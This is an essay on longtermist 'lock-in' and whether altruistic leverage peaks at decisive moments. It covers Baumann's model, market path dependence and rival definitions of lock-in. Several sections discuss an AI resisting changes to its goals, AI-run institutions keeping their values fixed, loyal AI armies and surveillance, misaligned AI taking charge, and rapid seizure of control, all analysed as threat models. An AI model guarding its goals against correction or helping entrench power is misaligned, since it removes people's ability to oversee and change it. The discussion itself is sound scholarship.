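# Lock-in and altruistic leverage: whether the largest impact comes at decisive moments, and what follows if change is gradual

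## The claim about lock-in and the objection to it

Lock-in is an event or process after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some important feature of civilisation, such as the values of the people in power. Human extinction would cause it, and so would a world government able to enforce one constitution for millions of years. Longtermists discuss the idea most. They think the effects of present actions on the very distant future deserve much more weight than they usually get. Writers disagree about the exact definition of lock-in, but many expect the best chance to do lasting good to come shortly before it happens.

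In *Chaos theory, attractors and longtermism*, Tobias Baumann (2020) wrote that lock-in is "generally associated with opportunities for exceptionally large impact", but he denied that this association has to hold. If a civilisation converges gradually to an equilibrium, or to a compromise between value systems, there may be "no unusually effective levers" and no "phase transitions" at which a modest effort could decide the whole outcome. He conceded that even a gradual lock-in would make our influence more predictable than it would be if civilisation drifted forever.

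Baumann's objection is modest. He says that the usual view "isn't necessarily true", and one coherent case of lock-in without a special moment is enough to establish that. This leaves open whether lock-in usually comes with such a moment. He was closer to the usual view in an earlier post, *How can we influence the long-term future?* (2019). He argued there that the eventual steady state matters most, because it would last for billions of years, and that altruists alive today have more impact if it is near. By 2020 he no longer assumed that lock-in implies large impact.

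### Why longtermists look for decisive moments

Interest in lock-in starts from a calculation of expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible results, each multiplied by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which is worth £3, and then treats the human future the same way. If humanity had only a 0.1% chance of lasting the billion years until Earth becomes uninhabitable, with ten billion people in each century, that future would hold 100 quadrillion people over its ten million centuries. The expected number of future people would then be 100 trillion, over 10,000 times the number alive now. If the chance of survival were a thousand times smaller, there would still be more than ten expected future people for every living one. The argument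 also rests on the moral premise that agony and joy matter equally whenever they occur.

Large numbers are no help to an altruist who cannot predictably affect them. The effects of an action may wash out, meaning that they shrink toward zero over time. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, accept that this is true of some decisions. They respond with the idea of a persistent state, a condition in which the world can be expected to remain for an extremely long time once it gets there. Greaves and colleagues picture a golf ball that the wind blows about a green. The ball keeps rolling back and forth on the turf, but if it drops into a hole, it stays there. If one hole is better than another, and a tap now changes the odds of the ball landing in each, the effect of the tap lasts as long as the ball stays in the hole.

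William MacAskill has since applied this reply to values and institutions in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He argues that they have always changed, partly because rulers die and cannot fix their successors' values, but that technology could remove both limits. For instance, artificial intelligence could enforce a constitution indefinitely. MacAskill and Guive Assadi describe "moments of lock-in" that altruists could postpone or improve in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026).

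Sometimes lock-in is linked to lasting effects by definition. Hutchinson (2026) observes in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that people often use "lock-in" for any event that predictably affects the very long-run future. But an event can have enormous effects that nobody can alter. Baumann's 2019 post gives the example of an altruist in 1700 who somehow knows that the industrial revolution is coming but would still struggle to find a way to change how it turned out.

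The altruist of 1700 lacks leverage, which is the change in the expected long-run outcome per unit of effort spent at a given time. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020) uses a similar notion, the expected good that a unit of resources does when someone spends it directly at a given time instead of investing it. On MacAskill's account, this depends on what people know and who they are. A hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future, but had no way of finding that out, lived at a "pivotal" time but was not influential in this sense. A poor farmer today may have no access to the opportunities open to a rich philanthropist.

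Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds that MacAskill's definition leaves unclear whose probabilities go into the expectation and where direct spending ends and investment begins. For example, persuading people to adopt better values could count as either. Both questions need answers before anyone can check a claim that leverage peaks at some date.

Intuitively, altruistic leverage should peak just before lock-in. Drift undoes whatever an altruist achieves long before lock-in, and little can be changed afterwards. Baumann objects that leverage may have no peak.

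### Baumann's model of the world state

A ball on hilly ground shows how that could be. The bottom of a valley is an attractor, a state toward which a system moves from many starting points. Its basin of attraction is all the ground from which the ball rolls to that bottom, and a ridge separates one basin from the next. A slight push on the ridge determines which valley the ball ends up in, while the same push halfway down the slope doesn't change where it ends up. A ball balanced on a hilltop is also at rest, but the hilltop is not an attractor, because the slightest disturbance sends the ball away for good.

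Suppose instead that a ball rolls down the side of a single long valley and comes to rest somewhere along its level floor. Shifting the ball a centimetre lengthwise at any stage of the descent moves its resting place by about a centimetre. If gusts of wind blow along the valley, the range of likely resting places narrows as the ball comes down, so the outcome does become more settled even though there is no ridge.

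Baumann replaces the position of the ball with a description of civilisation at time t, written s(t) = (p, c, a).

- p is a list of the shares of power that different value systems hold. The shares add up to 1.
- c is the degree of cooperation between them, from 0 (everyone acts purely out of self-interest) to 1 (everyone pursues a perfect compromise).
- a is technological capability, from 0 (no technology at all) to 1 (every physically possible technology is available).

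A rule f then moves the state forward one step at a time:

s(t+1) = s(t) + f(s(t))

The rule f represents everything that changes the world, including innovation, shifts in influence and value drift, which is continuing, unintended change in the values of the powerful. In a hypothetical case with two value systems, the division of power is p = (0.60, 0.40), cooperation is c = 0.30 and technology is a = 0.50. If f in this state moves 0.01 of the power from the stronger system to the weaker and adds 0.02 to cooperation and 0.01 to technology, the next state is p = (0.59, 0.41), c = 0.32, a = 0.51. The rule then applies afresh to those numbers. A state where f equals zero is a fixed point, because nothing changes any more.

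In the long run such a system can do several things:

- One actor may end up dominant, an outcome Baumann calls a singleton. One entry of p is then 1 and the rest are 0, so c no longer matters. This is a fixed point only if the winner manages to preserve its goals, which may be hard, and which some value systems would not even want.
- Several powers may coexist stably. If c = 1, they pursue a joint compromise, and the result is in many ways equivalent to a singleton with compromise values. If c is lower, the powers never fully cooperate.
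- Civilisation may go extinct, which is the case a = 0. The other numbers then stop mattering.
- The state may go round in a cycle. Baumann thinks this fairly plausible for values, and less so for technology, which tends to rise unless catastrophe strikes. More complicated repeating patterns are also possible.
- There may be no convergence at all, or some features may settle while others go on drifting.

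Barring extinction, technology could settle at full maturity or get stuck at a lower level, and either outcome could occur with any distribution of power.

Whether civilisation will ever settle is an open question. Baumann mentions the argument that stable states outlast drifting ones, so over millions of years a civilisation should eventually fall into a stable one. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, uses the golf ball for this argument too, but allows that the ball may never find a hole or may easily be knocked out of one. Baumann replies that biological evolution has run for billions of years without the mix of animals and plants reaching an equilibrium (though a few species have barely changed). He also points out that attractors are defined by many possible starting points, whereas history has only one, which may not lie in any basin. Both analogies,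 with golf and with evolution, are weak evidence for a forecast in either direction.

Even an exact rule does not guarantee prediction. Chaotic systems are fully deterministic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Tarsney, in *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, raises the worry that if societies behave chaotically, our inability to measure the present precisely may prevent us from influencing them predictably.

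In this model an altruist's effort is a small change to s, and its effect depends on f. If history is heading for a singleton, the effort might change which values win, which is an all-or-nothing effect. If it is heading for a division of power, the effort might raise one party's final share from 0.40 to 0.41, or make the parties slightly more cooperative. Baumann remarks that many possible effects are gradual like this, whereas people usually imagine a change of trajectory as a completely different result.

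But Baumann doesn't specify f, and he grants that for some choices of f a small push leads to big differences later. So the model shows that a civilisation could settle without a decisive moment, but not how likely that is. It also doesn't include a measure of how good each end state would be, which any calculation of leverage needs. Baumann notes that altruists who look forward to a flourishing future tend to want a higher value of a, while those who mainly want to reduce suffering tend to want a lower one, at least insofar as more technology means far larger populations.

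### Three meanings of "exceptionally large impact"

The disagreement centres on an ambiguous phrase. An impact can be large in absolute terms, because it is expected to save or improve an enormous number of lives. It can be large compared with what the same effort would achieve at other times, which is what a peak in leverage means. Or it can be large compared with what the same person could achieve now through other kinds of action.

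In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) distinguishes the view that long-run effects are the main determinant of the value of our actions from the view that we live at the most influential time ever. He finds it striking that people so often hold both, since they are very different claims. Greaves and MacAskill defend only the comparative claim that the best available benefits to the far future are many times larger than the best available benefits to the near future. They say explicitly that the near-term benefits need not be small in absolute terms.

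Asteroid defence makes a good test case. Greaves and colleagues cite an estimate that a $20 billion deflection system could halve this century's risk of an extinction-level impact, from one in a million to one in two million. With 100 trillion expected future people, that would save 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each. This is a huge impact in absolute terms, and about ten times as cost-effective as the antimalarial bednets that Greaves and MacAskill use as their near-term benchmark, at around $4,000 per life. But building the system now is not much better than building it at another time, because asteroids arrive at roughly the same rate in every century and a later system would provide much the same protection.

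It doesn't even stand out among long-term projects. In an illustration from the same chapter, £1 billion of grants lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, which works out at about one life saved per pound. The AI figure is assumed, not measured, but it shows how much "exceptionally large" depends on the comparison.

Baumann's "unusually effective levers" best fit the comparison between times, which is the part of the usual view that gradual convergence would weaken most. The absolute claim is much harder to refute. Suppose a lasting compromise shaped the lives of 100 trillion people, and each party decided how a fraction of them lived, equal to its share of power. Raising the best party's share by one millionth of the total would then determine how 100 million people live, even if no year were better than any other for doing it. Whether that does more good than buying bednets depends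 on how much the increase costs.

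## What counts as lock-in

Whether lock-in requires a decisive moment depends partly on the definition. Some writers define it as losing the power to change things, others as losing uncertainty about how things will turn out. Under the second definition, a civilisation can be locked in while it still has the power to change things. The uncertainty can also disappear over thousands of years, with no identifiable date for the last chance to act.

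### Lock-in in markets

Economists wrote about lock-in decades before longtermists did, and their examples are easier to check. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and each driver may choose a side of the road. At first people drive on both sides. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else joins it, and paying a few drivers to switch would then achieve little.

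In his mathematical model, buyers arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also improves as more people adopt it. Puffert's *Path dependence* gives a version with numbers. A buyer who likes A initially gets a value of 10 from A and 8 from B, a buyer who likes B gets the reverse, and every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for everyone. While adoptions are close, all buyers pick their favourite, so the lead rises and falls at random. But when A is more than 20 adoptions ahead, even people who like B do better with A. Every new buyer then chooses A, and B never catches up.

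Arthur calls a market "flexible" if an arbitrarily small change in one technology's payoffs, at any stage, can still affect somebody's later choice. A market with a runaway leader is inflexible, because a small subsidy cannot close the widening gap. This does not mean that nobody can change the outcome. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, later described such a path as "not easy to change by standard tax or subsidy policies". A market can also be inflexible without lock-in. If adoption improves neither technology, buyers always take their favourite and a tiny subsidy sways no one. The outcome is then settled from the start, with the market splitting about evenly every time.

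David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, uses "lock-in" to mean that a system has entered a "trapping region", the basin of attraction around a stable equilibrium, and cannot leave without some outside force or shock. The equilibrium may be the best one available, or a bad one that people put up with because each would switch only if the others did. David was replying to the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who on his account used the word only for situations that everyone knows they would gain by leaving, even after paying the full cost of the move. He thought this made little sense, since rational people would soon leave such a situation.

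This difference explains part of the long dispute over the QWERTY keyboard. Puffert reports estimates of QWERTY's disadvantage against the Dvorak layout ranging from 2 to about 10 percent, which is probably too little to justify retraining the world's typists. So there is no problem to solve by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, but typists are still locked in by David's.

Outside forces sometimes end a lock-in. David mentions microwave transmission, which from the 1950s undermined the regulation of American telecommunications and eventually led to the break-up of AT&T. Britain's small coal wagons, which the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked in 1915, survived until the state took over the railways and the mines after the Second World War. Gross's *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* describes how the railroads of the American South, acting as a cartel, converted 13,000 miles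 of track to standard gauge in two days in 1886.

Cantner and Vannuccini (2016), in *Innovation and Lock-in*, reviewed the theoretical models and concluded that market lock-in is "a transitory rather than a permanent phenomenon". New technologies keep arriving, and a critical mass of users can switch to one of them together. If users' tastes differ enough, they may never all settle on one product. In Cantner and Vannuccini's own model, a technology gains market share when its quality is above average, which by itself would give the best one a monopoly. But if technologies with small shares improve faster than the leader, the trend toward monopoly can reverse.

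This finding does not transfer directly to civilisations. The reversals needed an invention, or somebody able to act for the whole market at once. In a market, many people may want to change course but be unable to do it alone. Longtermists mostly worry about a ruler or world government that could change course but does not want to. A civilisation that had already made every important invention would also have no new one to disrupt it.

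Whether the railways count as a case of lock-in also depends on which feature one picks. The southern railroads' regional gauge turned out to be easy to reverse, but the one they adopted in its place had come from the mining tramway near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson got his early experience. Worldwide, the early gauges have kept their hold for two centuries. Puffert finds that wherever a country has sorted out a mixture of gauges, one of the earliest has become the standard.

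### Losing power and losing uncertainty

Ord (2020) writes in *The precipice* that humanity loses its potential by "getting locked into a bad set of futures", which could mean a permanent dystopia as well as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) quotes his definition of lock-in, which is that key aspects of a civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change".

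Finnveden and colleagues reject this definition because it would have to specify for whom change is impossible and what options they have. Suppose that a regime fills its courts and army with artificial minds designed to dislike any amendment to the constitution. The only thing stopping these minds from amending it is that they were made not to want to, so it is hard to say whether the constitution can be changed.

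Finnveden and colleagues define an important feature of the long-term future as locked in at a particular time if there is "notable uncertainty" before that time about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards, so that far fewer outcomes still have a non-trivial probability. They apply this to values in particular. Before global value lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The definition also covers cases that don't last forever but do last for millions of years and make a substantial difference to how good the future is.

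When Finnveden and colleagues discuss how stable an institution is, they use the forecasts of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still cannot predict the weather or the exact DNA of future people. Lock-in can presumably be defined by this observer's uncertainty too. If it were defined by ours, a historian who discovered a reliable law of social development would cause lock-in just by publishing it. Because the observer doesn't exist, people may be unable to tell whether lock-in has already happened.

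A simpler idea is that lock-in means things staying as they are. Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock in* has a definition of this kind, on which matters such as who is in power, or which ideologies dominate, stay fixed indefinitely. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that it is difficult to say how much has to stay the same. A loose standard lets in societies that nobody would call locked in, and a strict one leaves out societies that are stuck in a pattern of change. He considers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the best available, but he sees no sharp line between lock-in and lesser effects, because "notable" uncertainty and "significant" reductions have no fixed size. He therefore prefers to talk about persistent path-dependence, which has three conditions:

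- The effect could easily not have occurred if history had gone differently.
- It can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that this is long.
- It predictably changes the expected value of civilisation, even in the very distant future.

An invention that every civilisation eventually makes would fail the first condition. A convention about which side of the road to drive on might last a million years and still fail the third.

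Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Assadi, defines lock-in as civilisation entering a state that it is "extremely unlikely to ever leave", or entering that state's basin of attraction. This is close to David's trapping region if shocks big enough to allow an escape are very rare. Because entering the basin is enough, a civilisation could be locked in while it still looked nothing like its final form.

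### Four hard cases

The definitions give different answers in cases like these:

| Case | Almost impossible to change | Uncertainty falls sharply | Persistent path-dependence | Extremely unlikely to leave a state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ruler who could change course but never will | For the subjects only | Yes | Yes, if someone else could easily have ruled | Yes |
| Endless boom and bust | Yes, if nobody can stop it | Yes for the cycle, perhaps not for its timing | Yes, if it was avoidable and affects value | Yes, if a cycle counts as a state |
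| A would-be hegemon wins, then goes on changing | Depends on the aspect | Only if the victory settles most of what follows | Yes, if the winner makes a lasting difference to value | Only if "state" is very broad |
| A thoughtful society, open to argument but unlikely to change its mind | No | Yes | Depends on whether it could easily have concluded otherwise | Yes |

MacAskill does not define lock-in as a state that society cannot escape, because that would exclude cases he regards as central to what people mean by the term, such as an immortal dictator who reviews the constitution every year and always renews it. One could reply that the dictator's subjects cannot escape, but then somebody has to decide whose options count, which was the problem with Ord's wording. If lock-in is a matter of probability, the case clearly counts as lock-in provided that the dictator really will never change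 course, but that is a lot to assume. If he has a 0.1% chance of changing his mind each year, the constitution has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and almost none of lasting ten thousand. For it to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly chance would have to be about one in 1.4 million.

A society that swings forever between boom and bust is always changing, but the range of futures open to it is narrow. MacAskill uses this example to show what a strict standard of persistence would leave out. The example also shows that uncertainty is always about a particular question, since everyone may know that the cycle will continue without knowing whether the year one million will fall in a boom. For most moral purposes the timing doesn't matter much, because the average over the whole cycle determines how good the future is.

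MacAskill's example of rival hegemons is the United States and China, one of which comes to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligent AI. The winner's system of government might then change dramatically, but he thinks that who won could still affect the expected value of the long-run future. Describing this as entering a state that civilisation will never leave is awkward, unless every form that the winner's rule might later take counts as one state.

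The contest also shows that an event can change the chance of a good future a lot while removing little of the uncertainty about it. Suppose the two sides are equally likely to win, and the long-run future turns out well with probability 60% under one of them and 40% under the other. Before the contest the chance of a good future is 50%, and afterwards it is 60% or 40%. If we measure uncertainty by the variance p(1 − p), it falls from 0.25 to 0.24, a drop of only 4%, so hardly anything has been locked in. Yet the chance of a good future differs by 20 percentage points depending on who wins, which would matter enormously to a longtermist. An event can therefore have very important, persistent, path-dependent effects without coming close to lock-in as *AGI and Lock-in* defines it.

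Finnveden and colleagues bring up the thoughtful society themselves, as a weakness of their definition. It does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current best guess from a society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, but would still listen. Ord's wording does better here, because the thoughtful society keeps the power to change. On MacAskill's conditions, the answer depends on how it reached its conclusions. If careful reflection would have brought almost any society to the same place, then those conclusions could not easily have been different, and the first condition fails. (The fact that this society reflected at all may have been a near thing, and could count as path-dependent in its own right.)

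The dictator and the thoughtful society could both change, but probably won't. They differ in how they would respond to a good argument, which none of the four definitions directly addresses. This difference may matter most to an altruist, because a society that listens leaves some leverage to anyone who finds an argument it has overlooked.

### Deadlines and peaks

If lock-in is a loss of uncertainty, it comes in degrees and can happen over centuries. Finnveden and colleagues describe how people who are reluctant to fix their values could first make society stable in other ways, then keep reflecting for hundreds of years and gradually grow more confident about what they want. Their values could become highly stable without "any sharp point" at which lock-in took place. This fits Baumann's idea of gradual convergence very well, but is harder to reconcile with a definition that refers to lock-in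 at a particular time.

Rulers who want to hold on to power could take the same gradual route. MacAskill imagines a world government that is secure for 10 years and uses them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each period carries a 10% risk of overthrow, the regime starts with a 12% chance of surviving twenty periods, which add up to more than ten million years. Once it has survived the first ten periods, after about ten thousand years, it has a 35% chance of surviving the rest. Its future has become a good deal more certain over many years rather than in any single one. MacAskill concludes that the point of no return could come well before the technology for permanent control exists.

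If lock-in is a loss of the power to change things, on the other hand, it implies a deadline after which leverage is practically zero, though the deadline may be blurred because power can fade. The deadline alone does not make the time just before it special, though many people infer that it does. For leverage to peak then, it must first rise. If polling stations close at 10 p.m., nobody can vote at 11, but a vote cast at breakfast counts as much as one cast at 9:59.

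The race between technologies A and B works the same way. With Puffert's numbers, A is certain to win once it leads by 21 adoptions, and certain to lose once it trails by 21 (if buyers who are indifferent stick with their favourite). In between, each new buyer is equally likely to favour either side, and A's chance of winning rises in a straight line with its lead. Recruiting one extra buyer for A therefore adds 1/42, or about 2.4 percentage points, to its chance of winning. This is true when the race is level, and equally true when A is 20 behind or 20 ahead. The purchase that finally tips the market is no more influential, in expectation, than the very first one. Once A has pulled away, an extra buyer makes no difference. So this market has lock-in in the full economic sense and a real deadline, but leverage never peaks. (A recruiter who knew the order of the queue could do better, but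 that would be an advantage of knowledge and not of timing.)

Value drift would make leverage rise as lock-in approaches. Suppose that drift erases a tenth of what remains of an altruist's achievement every decade, until lock-in preserves the rest. Work done a decade before lock-in permanently keeps 90% of its effect, work done a century before keeps 35%, and work done five centuries before keeps about 0.5%. Most people have this rising pattern in mind when they talk about lock-in, but drift is what causes it. Without drift, leverage would stay flat until the same lock-in date and then drop to zero.

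Leverage can also fall long before a deadline if change gets more expensive as a system grows. Converting Spain's railways to the standard gauge would cost an estimated $5 billion, according to Puffert, and the expense has deterred the country. Adopting that gauge would have cost far less when there was hardly any track, but early railway builders often did not foresee how much a common gauge would matter. Altruists who do foresee such a problem should act early, even if the deadline is distant.

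## The case that lock-in gives outsized leverage

The usual case for aiming at lock-in rests on five premises:

1. The future may be very long.
2. Most effects of what people do today wash out.
3. Some states of civilisation could last for much of that long future.
4. Nothing has yet settled which of those states will arrive.
5. While the matter is open, people can affect which one arrives.

If all five are true, anyone who makes a better state slightly more likely does good that lasts as long as the state does. Greaves and MacAskill use this argument from persistent states against the claim that the effects of our actions wash out over time, though their version also requires the states to differ significantly in value.

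Lukas Gloor had already made a version of the argument about AI in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016). An AI chooses its actions according to its current goals, and acquiring different ones could be disastrous by that standard, so a capable AI will try to stop anyone from changing them. Gloor concluded that the goals of a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at nearly everything, would plausibly be much more stable than any constitution and could govern the future for millions or even billions of years. He called AI "the ultimate lever" and thought that in a future without such an AI, whatever altruists achieve in the coming decades would "dilute" as societies changed or collapsed.

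A formula helps to show what each premise contributes. Suppose an action raises the probability of the better of two states by Δp, that this state is better by D per year, and that either state would last T years. Then

expected impact = Δp × D × T

A long future and lasting states make T large, and an open outcome that people can affect makes Δp greater than zero. The five premises leave out D, so they allow for two states that could both last forever and be about equally good. Tarsney calls these "neutral attractors", as quoted in the forum comment *Surely "lock-in" implies stability and persistence?*

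The premise about washing out implies a small T for most other good works, so it makes the product larger relative to theirs without increasing it. A case for high leverage also needs each unit of effort to shift the odds a lot, and none of the five premises is about effort. A person could accept all five and still think that moving the odds by one in a million would take the whole world's income.

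### A long future in which most effects fade

Greaves and MacAskill use three estimates of the expected number of future beings. The restricted estimate, 10^14, is for a humanity that stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammalian species. The low estimate, 10^18, corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system. Their main estimate is 10^24, and they think any reasonable figure must be higher.

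Pessimism about survival lowers these numbers surprisingly little. A 50% chance that there will be no future people only halves the expected total. If the baseline is 10 billion people per century for a million years, adding a 1% chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years raises the expected total a hundredfold. Rejecting the premise requires being nearly certain that the future will be short. *AGI and Lock-in* lists one such view, that humanity will almost certainly be extinct within a million years, among the alternatives to its own. Many people are uneasy that small probabilities of vast populations drive the whole estimate, which is why Greaves and MacAskill also run their calculations on the restricted figure.

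The premise that most effects wash out is about expected effects. A trivial act may change who meets whom, and so who is born, and its actual consequences may never end. But nobody can foresee whether those consequences will be good or bad, so they add almost nothing to the act's expected value.

Some works do last for centuries. Gloor mentions the American constitution and the League of Nations, which failed to prevent the next war but helped to shape the United Nations. Religions have lasted longer than either. These examples do little to weaken the premise, because a few centuries are very short compared with a million years. An effect that halves every 500 years falls to about a thousandth of its original strength after 5,000 years, and about a trillionth after 20,000.

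### How an institution could keep its goals

Most of the dispute is over the third premise. Even extinction, which seems the easiest case of a lasting state, may be less final than it looks. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill estimates a more than 50% chance that another species would rebuild civilisation after us if most other mammals survived. He thinks it about 50% likely that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos if nobody here did. If these replacements would be as good as we are on average, preventing human extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it first appears. Preventing extinction also does lasting good only if humanity then survives for a long time. *A critical analysis of the case for strong longtermism* argues that Greaves and MacAskill's whole argument depends on persistent states other than extinction, and questions whether any are plausible.

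*AGI and Lock-in* makes the most detailed case that lock-in is feasible. It assumes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Finnveden and colleagues argue that, with such AI, people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years. They say little about how likely this is.

An institution of this kind first has to store its goals in enough detail. Writing is a poor medium for that. We cannot, for example, ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about moral problems that later technology created. A stored mind could answer such questions, such as a digital emulation of a human brain or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders.

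The stored mind must then survive hardware faults, which engineers already know how to handle. Suppose a machine gets one step in a thousand wrong, at random. If three machines do every step and the majority answer is used, an error gets through only when two machines fail at once, which happens about three times in a million steps. With five machines it happens about once in 100 million steps, and with seven about once in 29 billion. Each extra pair of machines makes errors roughly 300 times rarer, so a computation 300 times as long needs only two more machines to be equally reliable. For a computation of w operations, the hardware has to grow in proportion to log(w) and the total work in proportion to w log(w), which is practical even for enormous computations.

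The calculation relies on machines failing independently. A meteor that destroys a data centre destroys every copy in it, so the institution would also have to spread its copies around the world, and later through space.

But even a perfectly copied AI could change its goals. To run anything, it has to keep learning, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking (as they seem to be in people), new experience might shift them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that whenever a difficult question came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original, unchanged AI, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

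The briefing might sway the original. The institution could therefore brief many copies separately, giving them the evidence and arguments in different orders, and let them discuss the question and vote. A majority vote removes random drift, but it fails if nearly every copy that hears a particular argument changes its view. In that case, Finnveden and colleagues propose giving a faithful summary of the new view to copies that have not heard the argument. If those copies are confident that the new view breaks a rule they never wanted broken, the institution can treat the change as drift and keep its AIs away from the argument in future. A very cautious institution could ban whole areas of philosophy, or stop technological progress so that no new questions arise.

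These last resorts explain why the authors are more confident about some timescales than others. They are especially confident that a society could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so even if it stagnated completely. Lasting for trillions of years requires new technology to leave Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable, and leaving risks meeting aliens. Aliens aside, the authors think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they consider the case robust enough to justify a probability of at least 20%. They admit that they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift.

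Lock-in also depends on giving an AI the intended goals, which is the unsolved alignment problem. Solving an easier version would be enough, because the AI would only need to be human-level, and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods because it could forbid rivals to use faster ones. If nobody solves even this version, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge rather than a return to ordinary politics.

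### Doubts about stable goals

In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Magnus Vinding replies to Gloor and doubts that anyone will build a highly capable system that serves one supreme goal. A robot whose only goal was to play good chess would need a huge number of tools and subsystems before it could protect that goal from outside threats, and many of those subsystems would have goals of their own, such as keeping the larger system running. If playing good chess conflicted with these lesser goals, they might override it. Vinding points out that people already have competing drives like these.

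Vinding illustrates the disagreement by treating Gloor's argument as a chain of eight steps and multiplying their probabilities. Someone with Gloor's confidence, giving each step between 93% and 99%, gets 77% for the whole argument. Vinding's own rough numbers give a probability of 0.00000004. Even 75% for every step gives only 10%, and 50% gives 0.4%. He says he picked the numbers more or less at random.

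The multiplication is a fair warning against trusting a long story because each step seems plausible. But it counts against lock-in in general only if lock-in needs all eight steps, and it doesn't. In Gloor's scenario, one system quickly outgrows everything else, whereas the institution in *AGI and Lock-in* could consist of many human-level systems monitoring each other, and it need not arrive suddenly. Nor is 0.4% negligible by longtermist standards. Greaves and MacAskill assume only a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century and still find that reducing it does more good than providing bednets. Vinding's better reply is that altruists might do more good by influencing a broad class of likelier futures with lower stakes. This is a claim about leverage, and it is consistent with the third premise.

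The economist Robin Hanson argues that immortality doesn't guarantee stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* on Overcoming Bias, he observes that firms, clubs, cities and nations are all roughly immortal, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, and people rewrite it constantly. These examples are good evidence that immortality alone isn't enough, but weaker evidence against the stability of an institution that can consult its founders, since no firm can bring back its 1950 staff exactly as they were and ask them to vote on its current plans. Hanson also expects any power that dominates Earth to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues largely agree, but a billion years is enough for the argument, since the restricted estimate needs only a million.

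### What has ended regimes before

No regime in history has lasted even ten thousand years, so those who accept premise 3 have to explain why the future should be different, which they do one cause at a time.

| Cause of change | Past example | Why it might weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Death and new generations | Changes of leader in the Soviet Union and China | Digital minds need not age, and medicine may end ageing in people |
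| Invasion | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
| Rebellion | Coups by soldiers, or with their consent | Loyal AI systems could replace soldiers and police |
| New technology | Printing, which helped Protestantism to spread | Eventually there may be nothing important left to invent |
| Natural disaster | The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs | An AI civilisation could do without sunlight for several years |

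Some rows are more convincing than others. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist powers, but it also cites Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, because other people would remove him first. Ending ageing might therefore do little for a regime unless it could also prevent coups.

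The entry on rebellion matters most for that reason. A ruler today depends on people who can refuse orders, but a loyal AI army would remove that dependence, and Finnveden and colleagues think he could assign one AI to watch each citizen. MacAskill expects something less like a police state, because if rulers can choose the preferences of the beings they create, most of the population may sincerely support the regime and not need watching. Finnveden and colleagues worry most about computer security here, since a single successful hack could do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

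*AGI and Lock-in* uses Ord's estimate of about one chance in 10,000 per century that a natural event permanently destroys humanity or its civilisation. Over a million years, that risk would leave a civilisation as fragile as ours only a 37% chance of survival. The claim that lock-in could last millions of years therefore depends on AI civilisation being much sturdier than ours. It probably would be, because the worst asteroids and eruptions do most of their global damage by blocking the sunlight that plants need, and AI systems don't depend on plants for food.

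Holden Karnofsky's *Weak point in "most important century"* adds the wish for improvement to the list of causes of change that could fade. Elected governments keep changing things partly because they can still make their voters' lives better. When little room for improvement remains, a government might prefer to keep things as they are. But Karnofsky doesn't think the loss of every cause on the list would be enough to establish lock-in, because societies would still compete with each other.

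### Competition and the division of space

Competition could change a civilisation's values even if no individual AI ever changed its own. Vinding quotes Hanson's view that even if AIs' values were protected, they would still drift through competition and shifts of influence. In Baumann's notation, error correction preserves each value system's goals but not p, the list of the systems' shares of power. Suppose two systems start with half the power each and one grows 1% faster every year. After 500 years it holds over 99% of the power, although neither system's goals have changed.

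Karnofsky gives three reasons why such competition might stop. The first group to develop AI that automates science could gain the equivalent of a centuries-long lead within months and use it to take control of Earth. The major powers might see this coming and agree to divide up the galaxy instead. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack.

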